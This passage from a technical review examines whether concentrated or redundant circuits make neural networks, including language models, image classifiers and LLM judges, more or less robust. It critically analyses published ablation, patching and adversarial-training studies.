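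The finding that robust models need fewer edges is more certain than the size of the difference. All four robust models that passed the attack check needed at most 2,000 edges for either target. They were all compared with the same standard model, so an unusual training run for that model would affect all four comparisons. Elimadi therefore trained another pair on a different collection of web text. In that pair, the standard model needed 4,000 edges for the 90% target and 8,000 for the 95% target, while the robust model needed 1,000 and 2,000.

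The evidence comes from one small model, one kind of adversarial training and one well-matched task, in a single-author preprint. Elimadi used one fixed set of 200 prompts for the circuits and did not measure how much the results would change with other prompts, although Méloux and colleagues found that resampling prompts can change a circuit considerably.

Elimadi also used conditional co-ablation to look for backup components, but the resulting circuits had only 10 to 14 nodes (attention heads and MLP blocks) and were far less than 85% faithful, so this check cannot show whether the much larger circuits at the 90% and 95% targets contain many or few backups.

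The GPT-2 results partly match the prediction from Tsipras and colleagues' model, since robust training reduced the number of features in use. But that prediction assumed an attack with a separate budget for each feature. Elimadi's attack used an L2 budget for each token, and spreading a function over more features can help against L2 attacks. The results therefore only weakly support Tsipras and colleagues' explanation.

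### Redundant feature maps in image networks

Earlier work on image classifiers seemed to find that adversarial training increases redundancy. In *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022) compared ordinary and robust convolutional networks on CIFAR images and ImageNet. For each image, they turned every active feature map into a vector, calculated the cosine similarity between each pair, and grouped maps with a similarity above 0.95. A map counts as redundant if its group contains another map, and the number of groups is the effective number of active channels. For example, 64 active maps that form 40 groups count as 40 effective channels.

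Networks, especially wide ones, generally had more redundant maps when trained against stronger attacks. Carletti and colleagues interpret this as a loss of effective capacity, which could help explain why robust networks tend to be less accurate on clean images.

Cosine similarity may overstate redundancy in these networks because it is high for any two maps whose activations are all large and positive, even if they vary in opposite ways. The maps (10, 11, 9, 10) and (10, 9, 11, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although one is high where the other is low. Carletti and colleagues also found that robust networks have more maps that are positive almost everywhere on every image, which by itself would tend to raise the similarity.

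Similar maps are also not necessarily backups for one another, since a later layer may need all of them. Carletti and colleagues measured how similar the maps were, but did not remove any to test whether the others could replace them.

Another of their experiments suggests that redundant maps are not enough for robustness. They froze all the layers of a robust network except the last and retrained that layer on clean images, which left the feature maps unchanged. In a CIFAR-10 network trained with an L2 budget of 3, accuracy on clean images rose from 59.3% to 67.7%, but accuracy under attack fell from 22.9% to 8.7%. Much of the robustness had therefore depended on which features the final layer used. The effect was small in networks trained against weak attacks.

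The robust networks were also more vulnerable to misleading colour. When Carletti and colleagues added a coloured border five pixels wide to ImageNet photographs, covering less than 9% of the image, the robust networks lost more than twice as much accuracy as the ordinary ones. The border could affect many similar maps at once, which would make the errors a common-cause failure, but the experiment did not trace the errors to particular maps.

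### Random subsets of neurons

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, measured redundancy in a different way. They took the layer just before a network's output, kept a random subset of its neurons, and trained a new linear classifier on that subset for another task. If *n* is the number of neurons in the layer and *f* is the smallest number whose average accuracy reaches a chosen share of the full layer's accuracy, then

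diffused redundancy = 1 − *f*/*n*

An ordinary ResNet-50 has 2,048 neurons in this layer. Its diffused redundancy on CIFAR-10 was 0.9, meaning that about 205 random neurons were enough to reach 90% of the full accuracy. On a task with 102 kinds of flower, it was only 0.2, so about 1,640 neurons were needed to reach the same target. When the researchers dropped neurons at random, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 lost less accuracy than the ordinary one on all four tasks.

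Nanda and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They found that large enough random subsets of neurons did about as well as the same number of principal components. If a layer's activations vary mainly in a few directions, and each neuron reflects a mixture of them, many different subsets can preserve most of the information.

Suppose 100 neurons record different mixtures of ten quantities. Without noise, almost any ten neurons are enough to recover all ten quantities, so the other 90 are redundant. If training reduces the ten quantities to two, almost any two neurons are enough and the other 98 are redundant. Training can therefore simplify a network's features and make its neurons more redundant at the same time. This could connect the vision results to GPT-2, where adversarial training also concentrated the variation in fewer directions, although Elimadi did not test random subsets of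 neurons.

The layer's width mattered more than some attempts to change how neurons share information. When Nanda and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-50 with eight neurons in the layer, matching the full layer took more than 90% of those neurons. Varying the dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.8 made almost no difference, even though dropout should encourage a network to spread out information.

This test trains a new classifier on each subset of neurons, so it measures whether the remaining neurons still contain the information. The original network is not retrained when it loses neurons, so a high score here is weaker evidence of robustness to removal than a high score after an ablation that leaves the later layers unchanged.

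### Whether the results conflict

Robust image networks seem to have more redundancy, while the robust GPT-2 has a smaller circuit at high faithfulness. These findings don't conflict, because redundancy doesn't make every measure of circuit size larger. In an OR gate, for example, one copy is enough to produce the behaviour, but an experimenter has to remove every copy to destroy it.

The table shows this for networks in which every stage is necessary but any copy within a stage can do that stage's job.

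| Arrangement | Components | Smallest set that suffices | Smallest set whose removal breaks the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve stages, one component each | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| Six stages, two copies each | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Three stages, four copies each | 12 | 3 | 4 |
| Three stages, one component each | 3 | 3 | 1 |

With the total fixed at 12 components, having more copies means that fewer components are enough for the network to work and more must be removed to make it fail. The last two networks each need only three components, but one still works after losing any three of its twelve, while the other fails if it loses any. A network with a small faithful circuit can therefore be highly redundant or not redundant at all.

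However, Elimadi's circuits are not necessarily the smallest sufficient ones. EAP-IG scores interchangeable edges equally, so a circuit built from its ranking tends to include all the copies. Redundancy can therefore increase the reported size even when the smallest sufficient set stays the same.

### Measurements that would settle it

To find out whether adversarial training creates backups, researchers could estimate how many components the standard and robust models each need to perform the task, and how many must be removed to break it. If the robust model needs fewer components but takes more removals to break, interchangeable copies are a good explanation. If it needs fewer components and breaks after fewer removals, its mechanism is probably simpler. Repeating these measurements across all seven of Elimadi's models would show whether the number of copies changes steadily with robustness.

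*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* relates the two quantities exactly. A blocking set is a group of components that no faithful circuit can leave out entirely. In the network with three stages of four copies, the smallest blocking sets are the three groups of four. The paper proves that the smallest collection containing at least one member of every blocking set is the smallest faithful circuit, which here is one copy from each stage. Conversely, the smallest collection containing at least one member of every faithful circuit is the smallest blocking set.

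The proof assumes that adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. Elimadi's measure violates this assumption at the 95% target, because the robust circuit passes with 2,000 edges and fails with 4,000. Researchers would therefore have to measure the two quantities separately or use a stricter definition of faithfulness. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes one that satisfies the assumption under certain conditions, but its experiments cover only small image networks.

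An exhaustive search for blocking sets is practical only over whole heads and MLP blocks. GPT-2 small has 156 of these, which form 12,090 pairs and 620,620 triples, but its edges form about 528 million pairs. A faster test is to remove the highest-ranked components in growing groups until the logit difference falls below a fixed share of its original value. The number removed is an upper limit on the size of the smallest blocking set. Conditional co-ablation could lower this limit by re-ranking the remaining components after each removal, so that newly active backups move up the list.

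The tests would also have to include attacked prompts, because a circuit that matches a model on clean inputs may not match it on altered ones. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, circuits selected on sampled images stayed faithful throughout a small neighbourhood of those images in 10% to 47% of cases, depending on the dataset. Circuits selected with the paper's verification method stayed faithful in every case and were only slightly larger.

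An experimenter could measure how far each backup's output on an attacked name prompt moves from its value on the clean prompt. If all the backups shift together, a robust model's resistance would have to come from something other than redundancy, such as components that respond less to the attack.

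## Comparisons across circuits in existing models

Experiments that retrain networks cover few behaviours because each behaviour needs its own training runs. Existing models contain many circuits, some more concentrated than others, and researchers can compare them without changing any weights. But two circuits that differ in concentration usually also differ in task, answer format and how strongly the model favours the right answer.

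### Judges that contradict themselves

Developers often use one language model to grade another's output, but these judges can give contradictory verdicts when the requested answer format changes. In an example from *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

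The study covers two sizes of Gemma 3, two of Qwen2.5, and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model judged whether a sentence was grammatical, whether one statement followed from another, how similar two sentences were, how positive a review was, and how helpful a chatbot's response was. Every task had a version answered with a rating from 1 to 5 and a version answered in words, such as "Yes" or "No".

To find the circuits, Feldhus and colleagues paired prompts with opposite right answers and used a form of edge attribution patching that also scores connections between different positions in the text. They measured the expected rating, the sum of each rating times its probability. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 edges recovered nearly all the difference in expected rating between the paired prompts. For comparison, Gemma 3 12B has about 1.46 million candidate edges on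 the grammar task.

Edges that appear in both the rating and verdict circuits form a shared trunk, which the paper calls the Latent Evaluator. The remaining edges form a separate output branch for each format. On the grammar task in Gemma 3 12B, 3 of the 17 heads examined belonged to the trunk, 9 only to the rating branch and 5 only to the verdict branch.

Feldhus and colleagues then tested whether the trunk is specialised for judging. In Qwen2.5 7B, setting the trunk's outputs to zero lowered accuracy on clinical knowledge questions from 78% to 48%, while removing an equally large random set of components lowered it to 20%. They found similar differences in three other models and concluded that the trunk does little besides judging. However, guessing would score 25% on these four-option questions, so the random removals had broken the model, and doing less damage than that is weak evidence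 that the trunk is specialised. In Gemma 3 12B, removing the trunk did more damage than removing random components, leaving accuracy at 18% rather than 56%.

A further experiment copied the trunk's activations from a prompt that received the top rating into a verdict prompt that normally gets a negative answer. If the trunk carries a judgement that both formats use, the verdict should become positive. The table shows how often it did.

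| Task | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 100%* | 91.7%* | 25.0%* | 14.9% | 0% |
| Inference | 99.1% | 4.0% | 4.2% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Similarity | 100% | 5.1% | – | 50.0% | 96.8% |
| Reviews | 66.4% | 31.2% | 0% | 0% | 1.1% |
| Helpfulness | 100% | 41.2% | 22.2%* | 7.7%* | 5.3%* |

*26 or fewer pairs of prompts.

In Qwen2.5 7B, the trunk's activity was nearly always enough to decide the verdict, but in 11 of the 24 combinations fewer than 10% of verdicts changed. Feldhus and colleagues attribute these failures to the output branches. The inference task has three possible labels, and they suggest that the transferred signal is spread among them without making any one the top choice. That can't explain the 0% result for Gemma 3 27B on grammar, where the answer is yes or no.

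They acknowledge that a failed transfer could also mean that the trunk's activity depends on the format. Another of their results makes this more likely. Adding a direction derived from grammar ratings to Qwen2.5 7B raised its average rating on the inference task from 2.75 to 4.94. A direction derived from yes-or-no similarity questions instead lowered its similarity ratings from 2.86 to 2.08. The signal seems to carry over between subjects much better than between formats. A stable judgement with fragile output branches is therefore a good description of Qwen2.5 7B, but only one possible explanation for the other models.

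### Verdicts survive more removals than ratings

Feldhus and colleagues also ablated edges one at a time, from the highest-ranked down, by replacing their activations with values from the opposite prompt. Accuracy usually held until a certain number of edges had been removed, then collapsed. In the four models whose curves they show, verdicts consistently stayed accurate through more removals than ratings did. On the inference task, accuracy often dropped after a single edge was removed. They conclude that the verdict branches contain redundant pathways, while ratings pass through a few bottleneck heads.

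The answer format could produce the same pattern without any redundancy. Suppose a model represents the quality of a sentence as a number from 0 to 1, a good sentence scores 0.9, and each removed edge lowers the score by 0.03. If "Yes" requires at least 0.5, the verdict changes after 14 removals. On a rating scale with five equal bands, the top rating requires at least 0.8 and is lost after four removals. Both answers depend on the same number and the same edges. This explanation applies if a rating must match exactly to count as correct. Ablating edges in pairs would help to test it, because removing two edges in an OR gate should do far more damage than the combined damage from removing each separately.

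The removal results compare whole tasks, so they do not show that a model contradicts itself more often on items whose ratings depend on fewer heads. There is no obvious reason why it should, because asking for a verdict instead of a rating makes the model use another branch and leaves the rating branch intact. A bottleneck in the rating branch would matter more if the rating prompt itself changed, for example through a typing error.

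To connect concentration to inconsistency on individual items, researchers could ask the model about each item in both formats and mark those where its answers conflict. They could then calculate the Herfindahl index of the head effects for each item's rating prompt. If concentration causes the conflicts, the index should be higher for the conflicting items, even among items the model rates with equal confidence.

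### Circuit stability

A circuit's stability, meaning how far the same edges carry out a task across different prompts, might also help predict whether a behaviour generalises. When Feldhus and colleagues reworded the instructions, the new judging circuits overlapped with the originals about as much as circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped with each other. Only renaming the prompt's field labels noticeably reduced the overlap. The circuits were therefore fairly stable under rewording, although the models could still change their answers when the format changed.

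Redundancy makes it harder to predict generalisation from circuit stability. Feldhus and colleagues found that, in the larger models they studied, different data samples tended to yield circuits with different edges but largely the same components. They attribute this to several equivalent routes through the network. A model that uses head A for one wording and an equally good head B for another has an unstable circuit but robust answers. A stable circuit may also give wrong answers to every wording, if it relies on the same misleading cue each time. A study that used stability to predict generalisation would need to distinguish a change of route from a change in what the model computes.

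### How single tokens depend on heads

A model may depend on a few heads for one word of an answer and on many for the next. Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models*, measured this dependence token by token and asked whether it predicts errors. They switched off each of the 32 heads in a layer about 60% of the way through the network with a probability of 15%. They repeated this with 40 random masks and compared the resulting predictions for each token of the answer.

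Their measure is the mutual information between the mask and the next token:

MI = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

Suppose half of the masks make the model certain of "garden" and the other half make it certain of "bedroom". The average prediction is an even split, with an entropy of 0.69, while each separate prediction has an entropy of 0, so MI is 0.69. If every mask instead gives an even split, both entropies are 0.69 and MI is 0. The measure distinguishes a prediction that depends on which heads are on from one that is uncertain whichever heads are on. For the final score, Kim and colleagues discount disagreements between words with similar meanings.

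Kim and colleagues used 300 masks per example to estimate the importance of each head in Qwen3 4B to each token. A head's importance is the average change in the prediction when the head is off minus the average change when it is on. The Herfindahl index of the positive values gave an effective number of between nine and ten heads for the tokens with the highest MI. They take this to mean that such predictions depend on about ten heads rather than a few.

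Random error alone could produce nearly the same number. If none of the 32 heads mattered, about 16 would still have positive estimates by chance, and because these would differ in size, the effective number would be roughly ten. Kim and colleagues account for such errors with a permutation test. For each token, they shuffle which mask is paired with which change 1,000 times, recalculate the index each time, and record how far the real index lies above the shuffled ones.

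On three tasks where the answer is in a supplied text, tokens with higher MI had slightly more concentrated head effects by this standard. The correlations were 0.09 for CoQA (questions in a conversation), 0.14 for SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages) and 0.14 for BabiQA (simple stories about where people and objects are). On TriviaQA, where the model had to answer from memory, the correlation was −0.10. Concentration therefore explains very little of the difference in fragility between tokens, and the direction of the relationship depends on the task.

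Kim and colleagues then deliberately removed each token's most important heads. The table shows how often this changed the model's preferred token among the 200 tokens with the highest MI on each task.

| Heads removed | CoQA | SQuAD | BabiQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 14% | 25% | 22% |
| 2 | 33% | 19% | 32% | 35% |
| 4 | 36% | 19% | 41% | 57% |
| 8 | 43% | 25% | 42% | 63% |
| 16 | 43% | 25% | 31% | 61% |

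Among the 200 tokens with the lowest MI, at most 1% of predictions changed. Some difference between high-MI and low-MI tokens was expected, since a high MI already means that a token's prediction changes when heads are off. The more useful result is that removing one head out of 32 can change the answer, but usually does not, even for the most fragile tokens.

### Fragile answers and wrong answers

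Fragility under head removal can help find a model's confident mistakes. Among Qwen3 4B's more confident answers on BabiQA, 31% of the fragile ones were wrong, compared with 10% of the others. Discarding the more fragile half of the confident answers lowered the error rate from 16.0% to 5.6%, while choosing the half by entropy lowered it to 9.2%. On CoQA, the rate fell from 13.6% to 7.2% with fragility and to 10.8% with entropy.

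The signal worked less well when the model answered from memory. On TriviaQA, discarding fragile answers lowered the error rate from 34.4% to 14.7%, while using entropy lowered it to 13.3%. Fragility did not further help predict errors on this task once Kim and colleagues accounted for confidence and entropy. Yet TriviaQA has the highest rates in the table when two or more heads are removed, so dependence on particular heads does not by itself indicate an error. Kim and colleagues suggest that MLP blocks store the facts and attention heads only retrieve them, whether or not the stored facts are right.

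The signal also failed for Llama 2 7B on BabiQA. Llama's average MI was 0.002 for both right and wrong answers, compared with 0.014 and 0.022 in Qwen3 4B. Removing heads barely affected Llama's predictions, so its mistakes were as robust to removal as its correct answers.

Most of these experiments keep the prompt fixed. The one exception is an experiment in which Kim and colleagues removed the passage from the SQuAD prompts, and the average score for answer quality fell from 0.867 to 0.109. But removing the passage takes away the information needed to answer. They also used the experiment to test how well fragility ranks errors, and did not test whether the fragile answers changed first. A closer test would add a distracting sentence to each passage and check whether head-dependent answers change more often than equally confident answers that do not depend on particular heads.

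### Components that react and components that matter

Two studies from 2026 do change the prompts, but neither measures concentration. Instead, they address which components to measure, which any such comparison has to settle first. The components that change most when a prompt is altered are not necessarily the ones that cause the error.

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, altered 300 Wikipedia passages in six ways, using random characters, keyboard typos, random tokens, random words, synonyms and shuffled tokens. They tested four sizes of GPT-2 and two of Qwen2.5. The most damaging change depended on the measure. With 30% of the text altered, random characters changed GPT-2's continuations most, but random tokens raised its loss most, from 3.92 to 8.57. Part of that rise is probably unavoidable, because no model can predict randomly chosen tokens well.

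They also replaced tokens at the same positions with either random tokens or tokens chosen to raise the loss. Replacing up to 5% of tokens raised the smallest GPT-2's loss by 0.89 with random tokens and by 1.46 with chosen ones. The chosen tokens raised the loss more in all six models. Keeping the positions the same isolates the effect of an adversary's choice of tokens, so this design is a good basis for comparing concentrated and spread circuits.

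Chan and colleagues examined all 144 heads in the smallest GPT-2 on text altered with random tokens and by shuffling. They measured how much more widely each head spread its attention on the altered text, and how much of the lost performance returned when they restored the head's clean output. They compared both measures with four scores for what a head does. One score measures attention to the previous token, and another measures attention to earlier copies of the current text. The copying score measures how strongly a head promotes the token it attends to, and the induction score measures how strongly a head attends to what followed an earlier copy of the current text. The table gives the results for copying and induction.

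| Correlation across heads | Random tokens | Shuffled tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Induction score and wider attention | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Copying score and wider attention | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Induction score and recovery of the loss | −0.15 | −0.02 |
| Copying score and recovery of the loss | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Attention widened most in induction heads, but restoring copying heads helped most. This evidence is indirect because the table relates each response to a type of head and doesn't relate the two responses to each other. A copying head may also attend to the same place as before but pass on the wrong content, which a measure of attention would not detect.

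*Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* examines the same question for whole layers. It tested Phi-3.5, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on school mathematics problems altered with typos, scanning errors, simulated speech recognition errors, sound-alike words, and changes to spacing and capitals. For each layer, it measured how far the altered prompts moved the activations and how many wrong answers became correct when the experimenters restored the clean activations.

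Only Phi-3.5 and Llama 3 passed the study's check that restoring all layers at once repaired at least 80% of failures. In both models, restoration tended to help least in the layers that were disturbed most, with correlations between −0.72 and −0.88. However, neighbouring layers behave so similarly that each correlation is based on the equivalent of only three to five independent observations. The result is easier to understand for Llama 3, where the disturbance grows with depth and restoring early layers works best. In Phi-3.5, both the disturbance and the benefit of restoration are largest in early layers, which seems to conflict with such a strong negative correlation.

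The size of the disturbance was also a poor guide to wrong answers across models. Three other kinds of typing error changed the final layer's activations about five times as much in Llama 3 as in Phi-3.5, but Llama 3 kept 87–90% of its correct answers, while Phi-3.5 kept 60–72%.

The study also tested its repair adapters in different groups of layers. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy on altered problems for the three models with interpretable results.

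| Model | Earliest layers | Worst group of layers | Deepest layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | −1.4 | −5.3 | +0.2 | −8.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.6 | −7.8 | +0.3 | −13.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | −2.5 | −6.4 | +1.1 | −9.9 |

Adapters in the deepest layers did no harm but gave little benefit. An early adapter also changed what every later layer received on unaltered prompts, which may explain much of the damage. The layer groups where adapters did the most damage only loosely match the layers that patching identified. In Phi-3.5, patching worked best in layers 1–8, but adapters there lowered the score by at most 1.4 points, and the worst group was deeper in the model.

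Both studies suggest that identifying the components that react strongly to a changed input is a poor substitute for measuring causal effects. Researchers comparing concentration should therefore calculate the index from the effects of ablating or patching components, using both ordinary and altered prompts.

### Alternative explanations for a correlation

Even if concentrated circuits were more fragile across many tasks, the concentration might not be the cause. Harder tasks tend to leave a smaller margin between the right answer and the alternatives, and a smaller margin is easier to reverse regardless of how many components produce it.

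Answer format can also create a misleading correlation, as in this invented example.

| Circuit | Answer format | Effective number of components | Answers changed by typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes or no | 12 | 5% |
| B | Yes or no | 8 | 5% |
| C | Rating from 1 to 5 | 6 | 20% |
| D | Rating from 1 to 5 | 3 | 20% |

Across all four circuits, fewer components go with more changed answers, but within each format the number of components makes no difference. Model size raises a similar problem. The larger judges that Feldhus and colleagues studied kept working after more edges were removed, but larger models also differ from smaller ones in many other ways.

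By a standard calculation, detecting a correlation of 0.5 with 80% probability takes about 29 independent circuits, and detecting one of 0.3 takes about 85. The 25 judging circuits are too few for either, and they are not independent, because they come from only five models and share many components.

### A direct comparison

A direct test could use ten tasks in each of ten models, with the same answer format throughout. For each of the 100 circuits, researchers would measure the effective number of components, the intact logit difference, and the fall in that difference when the prompt changes. They could then fit

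fall = model effect + task effect + *a* × log(effective number) + *b* × intact logit difference

The model and task effects account for how fragile each model or task is in general. A negative *a* would mean that spread circuits lose less than equally confident concentrated ones. Researchers should estimate *a* separately for typos, random replacements, chosen replacements at the same positions, and a misleading sentence, because the simple mathematical models predict that spreading helps against only some of these changes. They would also need to ablate components in each circuit, since a circuit with low concentration may have no spare components.

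The same data could show why spreading a computation across components does or doesn't make it more robust. Researchers could measure how closely the errors of each pair of important components in a circuit correlate across altered prompts. Nearly independent errors would explain why spread circuits lose less performance, while errors that are usually in the same direction would indicate a common cause.

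## Single failures traced to components

Comparisons across many circuits average over inputs, so they cannot show which components caused a particular error. To find out, researchers take an input that misleads a model and remove or replace components to see whether the error disappears. If changing one component is enough, the error depends on that component. If the error persists, several components may produce it redundantly, or the researchers may have changed unrelated components. They need further tests to tell these explanations apart.

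### One head and an irrelevant number

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, gave language models physics problems that contain an irrelevant number. In one problem, the model must find the torque of a 20-newton force on a 0.4-metre lever at 60 degrees, which is 6.928 newton-metres. The prompt also includes the torque of a wrench in another workshop, which is 3.5, 6.9, 10 or 14 depending on the version. A computer algebra program confirmed that this number cannot affect the right answer.

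If *p* is the probability that a model gives to the right answer, its sensitivity on a set of four prompts is

*S* = log *p*(first prompt) − lowest log *p*(other three prompts)

Mishra and colleagues counted a set as sensitive if *S* was at least 0.5, meaning the probability fell by a factor of at least 1.65. Qwen2.5 7B was sensitive on 70 of 140 sets and Llama 3.1 8B on 32. This kind of distractor had its largest effects when the number was close to the right answer. On the torque problem, changing the other wrench's torque from 3.5 to 6.9 made the right answer about 23,000 times less likely in Qwen.

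This measures confidence, not accuracy. Qwen answered all four versions of the torque problem incorrectly. The log-probability of the right answer was already −45.5 on the first prompt, so the model had practically no chance of giving it even before the drop to −55.6. Its answer changed between these two prompts, from 13.86 to 6.84 newton-metres.

To locate the effect, Mishra and colleagues switched off attention heads on 20 strongly sensitive sets and calculated

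recovery = (*S* before − *S* after) / *S* before

A recovery of 1 means that the sensitivity has gone. The table gives the averages.

| Model | Change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Four heads in layer 16 off | 1.870 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Only head 11 in layer 16 off | 1.848 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Only head 26 in layer 16 off | 0.223 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | The same knockout in layer 10 | 0.374 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Random changes of equal size in layer 16 | 0.021 |
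| Llama 3.1 8B | Several heads in layer 21 off | 1.748 (95% interval −3.461 to 6.653) |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | Several heads in layer 44 off | 0.086 |

Head 11 accounts for nearly all of the effect in Qwen. Among combinations of the four heads, those with head 11 gave a recovery of at least 1.71, and those without it gave at most 0.24. The knockout barely changed accuracy on 40 other sets, from 70.0% to 71.3%, so it did not simply damage the model. No backup component restored the sensitivity.

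However, a recovery of 1.848 is an overcorrection. If *S* was 2 before the knockout, it is about −1.7 afterwards, so the model is now more confident on all three of the other prompts than on the first. It still reacts to the irrelevant number almost as strongly, but in the opposite direction. If the effect is roughly proportional to the head's output, halving that output would come closer to removing the number's influence.

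The result also depends on the kind of distractor. Mishra and colleagues seem to have chosen the four heads using the same 20 sets, so they also tested the heads on ten other sets. Recovery was above 0.5 in all five sets with an irrelevant quantity, such as a wall temperature, but below 0.35 in four of the five sets that restated the relevant quantity in other units, such as 200 watts as 0.2 kilowatts.

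The failure to find a similar head in Llama is weak evidence that Llama's sensitivity is more widely spread. The interval for Llama's recovery includes both no effect and complete recovery, partly because dividing by a small *S* makes the measure unstable. Later exploratory runs found a single Llama head with a recovery of 1.847, but the records of those runs are incomplete, and Mishra and colleagues do not rely on them. DeepSeek's low recovery is clearer, but it rules out only the heads tested in one layer.

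### Editing out a misleading cue

Removing heads one at a time works well when a single head carries an error. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) introduces COAR (component attribution via regression), which can search for larger groups. Its components are small, usually single convolutional filters or rows of a weight matrix. For each image, COAR switches off a random 5% or 10% of the components and records the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class. It repeats this tens of thousands of times, then fits a linear regression that scores how much each component raises or lowers the margin.

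To repair an error, the researchers compare these scores on misleading and ordinary images, then ablate the components that lower the margin most on the misleading images relative to the ordinary ones. They tried this on CLIP, a model that can classify pictures by matching them to written labels. CLIP recognised 95% of a set of household objects but often gave the wrong answer when the picture also contained an unrelated word such as "taxi".

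The table shows this repair and three others that Shah and colleagues made without further training. Models trained on the Waterbirds and CelebA photo datasets often learn misleading correlations, so the table gives each model's accuracy on the group of images where it did worst.

| Misleading cue | Components ablated | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Words added digitally to images, CLIP | 300 (0.4%) | 51% → 89% |
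| Real words in the photographs, CLIP | The same 300 | 54% → 86% |
| A blue square planted in training images, CIFAR-10 | 25 (1%) | 37% → 84% |
| Correlations in Waterbirds | 210 (0.9%) | 64% → 83% |
| Correlations in CelebA | 26 (0.1%) | 47% → 85% |

The edits had little effect on ordinary images, except on CelebA, where overall accuracy fell by 5%. The CLIP repair is particularly convincing because the researchers chose the components using only 15 pairs of images with digital text, yet the edit also worked on new images with real text.

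A share of 0.4% suggests that the effect of the text is fairly concentrated, but each row is a very small unit. In an image transformer of this size, one attention head uses 192 rows just to compute where to attend and what to copy. The 300 rows could belong to two heads or be scattered over all twelve layers, and we can't tell which from the count alone.

COAR is also better at finding concentrated errors than redundant ones. Suppose a misleading word lowers the margin by 1 through component A alone. Switching A off always raises the margin by 1, so A gets a score of −1. Now suppose A and B can each produce the full effect alone. Switching A off helps only when B is also off, which happens in about 5% of trials if COAR removes 5% of components, so A's score is −0.05. With three such components, each would score about −0.0025, which would be hard to distinguish from noise. Successful edits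 of this kind may therefore disproportionately involve concentrated errors.

### A repair that needed eight heads

An error may also be spread over many heads, so that correcting a few is not enough. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) reports such a case in Llama 3.1 8B. The model chose 9.11 when "Q:" and "A:" surrounded the question "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?", but correctly chose 9.8 when the question ended with "Answer:" instead.

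Sandoval copied the attention patterns of layer 10 from the working format into the failing one, and the model gave the right answer. Copying them in the other direction caused the error. The same procedure failed in layers 9 and 11, and copying the activations of whole layers produced gibberish. Within layer 10, any eight of the sixteen even-numbered heads were enough to fix the error, but seven were never enough, and odd-numbered heads never helped.

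Sandoval attributes the sharp threshold to a minimum number of numerical features that the heads must activate together. Simply adding up the heads' separate effects would also explain it. Suppose the logit difference between the right and wrong answers is −3.75 in the failing format, and each corrected head raises it by 0.5. Correcting seven heads brings it to −0.25, so the answer is still wrong, and correcting an eighth brings it to 0.25, so the answer is right. The logit difference rises steadily, but a test that counts only right answers shows an abrupt change. Under either explanation, correcting any seven heads would not fix the error.

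The evidence for this pattern is weak, however. Sandoval set the model to choose its most probable word every time, so 1,000 successful repeats of one prompt count as only one observation. Only two of the five number pairs produced the error in the failing format. The repair worked for 9.8 and 9.11 but failed for 10.9 and 10.11.

Sandoval's account of the head experiments also appears inconsistent. Testing every combination of even heads and every combination of odd heads 50 times each would take about 6.5 million runs, but Sandoval reports more than 3,000 trials in total and four to five hours of computing. Sandoval also writes in the introduction that the repair needs all 32 heads, which contradicts the later result.

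The split between even and odd heads is also suspicious, because a head's number has little to do with its function. If sixteen of the 32 heads were useful and their positions were random, the chance that all sixteen would have even numbers is about 1 in 600 million. A bug in the code that selects heads seems more likely than a real difference in function between even and odd heads. The case illustrates how a widely spread error could behave, but it needs independent replication before it can count as an example of one.

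### Heads that attend to text on X-rays

Hospitals often stamp text on X-rays, and a classifier may learn to use that text as a clue to the diagnosis. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) searched for heads that attend to such text in an image transformer trained on everyday photographs. In 123 of 200 chest X-rays, head 10 in layer 8 gave more than twice as much attention to the top-left corner as to the centre of the image. When they painted over the corner with the surrounding texture, the head's attention to the lungs rose by 52% on average in these images and hardly changed in the other 77.

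They next removed heads from a similar transformer that had further training on X-ray diagnosis. The table shows how often its predictions changed.

| Heads removed | 123 images with attention to the corner | 77 other images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 10 in layer 8 | 4.9% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| The same head and two others | 9.8% | 11.7% | 10.0% |

Removing these heads did not change predictions more often in the first group, as it should have if the heads passed information about the text to the diagnosis. Removing the first head from a second X-ray classifier changed only 0.5% of predictions. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that many other heads also carry the text's influence and make up for the missing ones.

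A simpler explanation is that the three heads never carried it. The researchers chose the two extra heads for their narrow attention, which is not evidence that a head responds to text. Neither gave more than 10% of its attention to any one part of the image, compared with 35% for the first head. The first head does respond to something in the corner, but the researchers found it in a model that had not learned to diagnose X-rays. It may simply attend to high contrast, since contrast in the corner was greater in the 123 images.

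Further training could have given this head a role in diagnosis. In a separate experiment with 200 images, Muhumuza and Kalenzi retrained the whole model, and the head still attended to the corner in 121 of the 123 images. But this doesn't show that later layers use what the head copies. In Xu's experiments on language models, heads with the expected attention pattern often had little effect on the answer.

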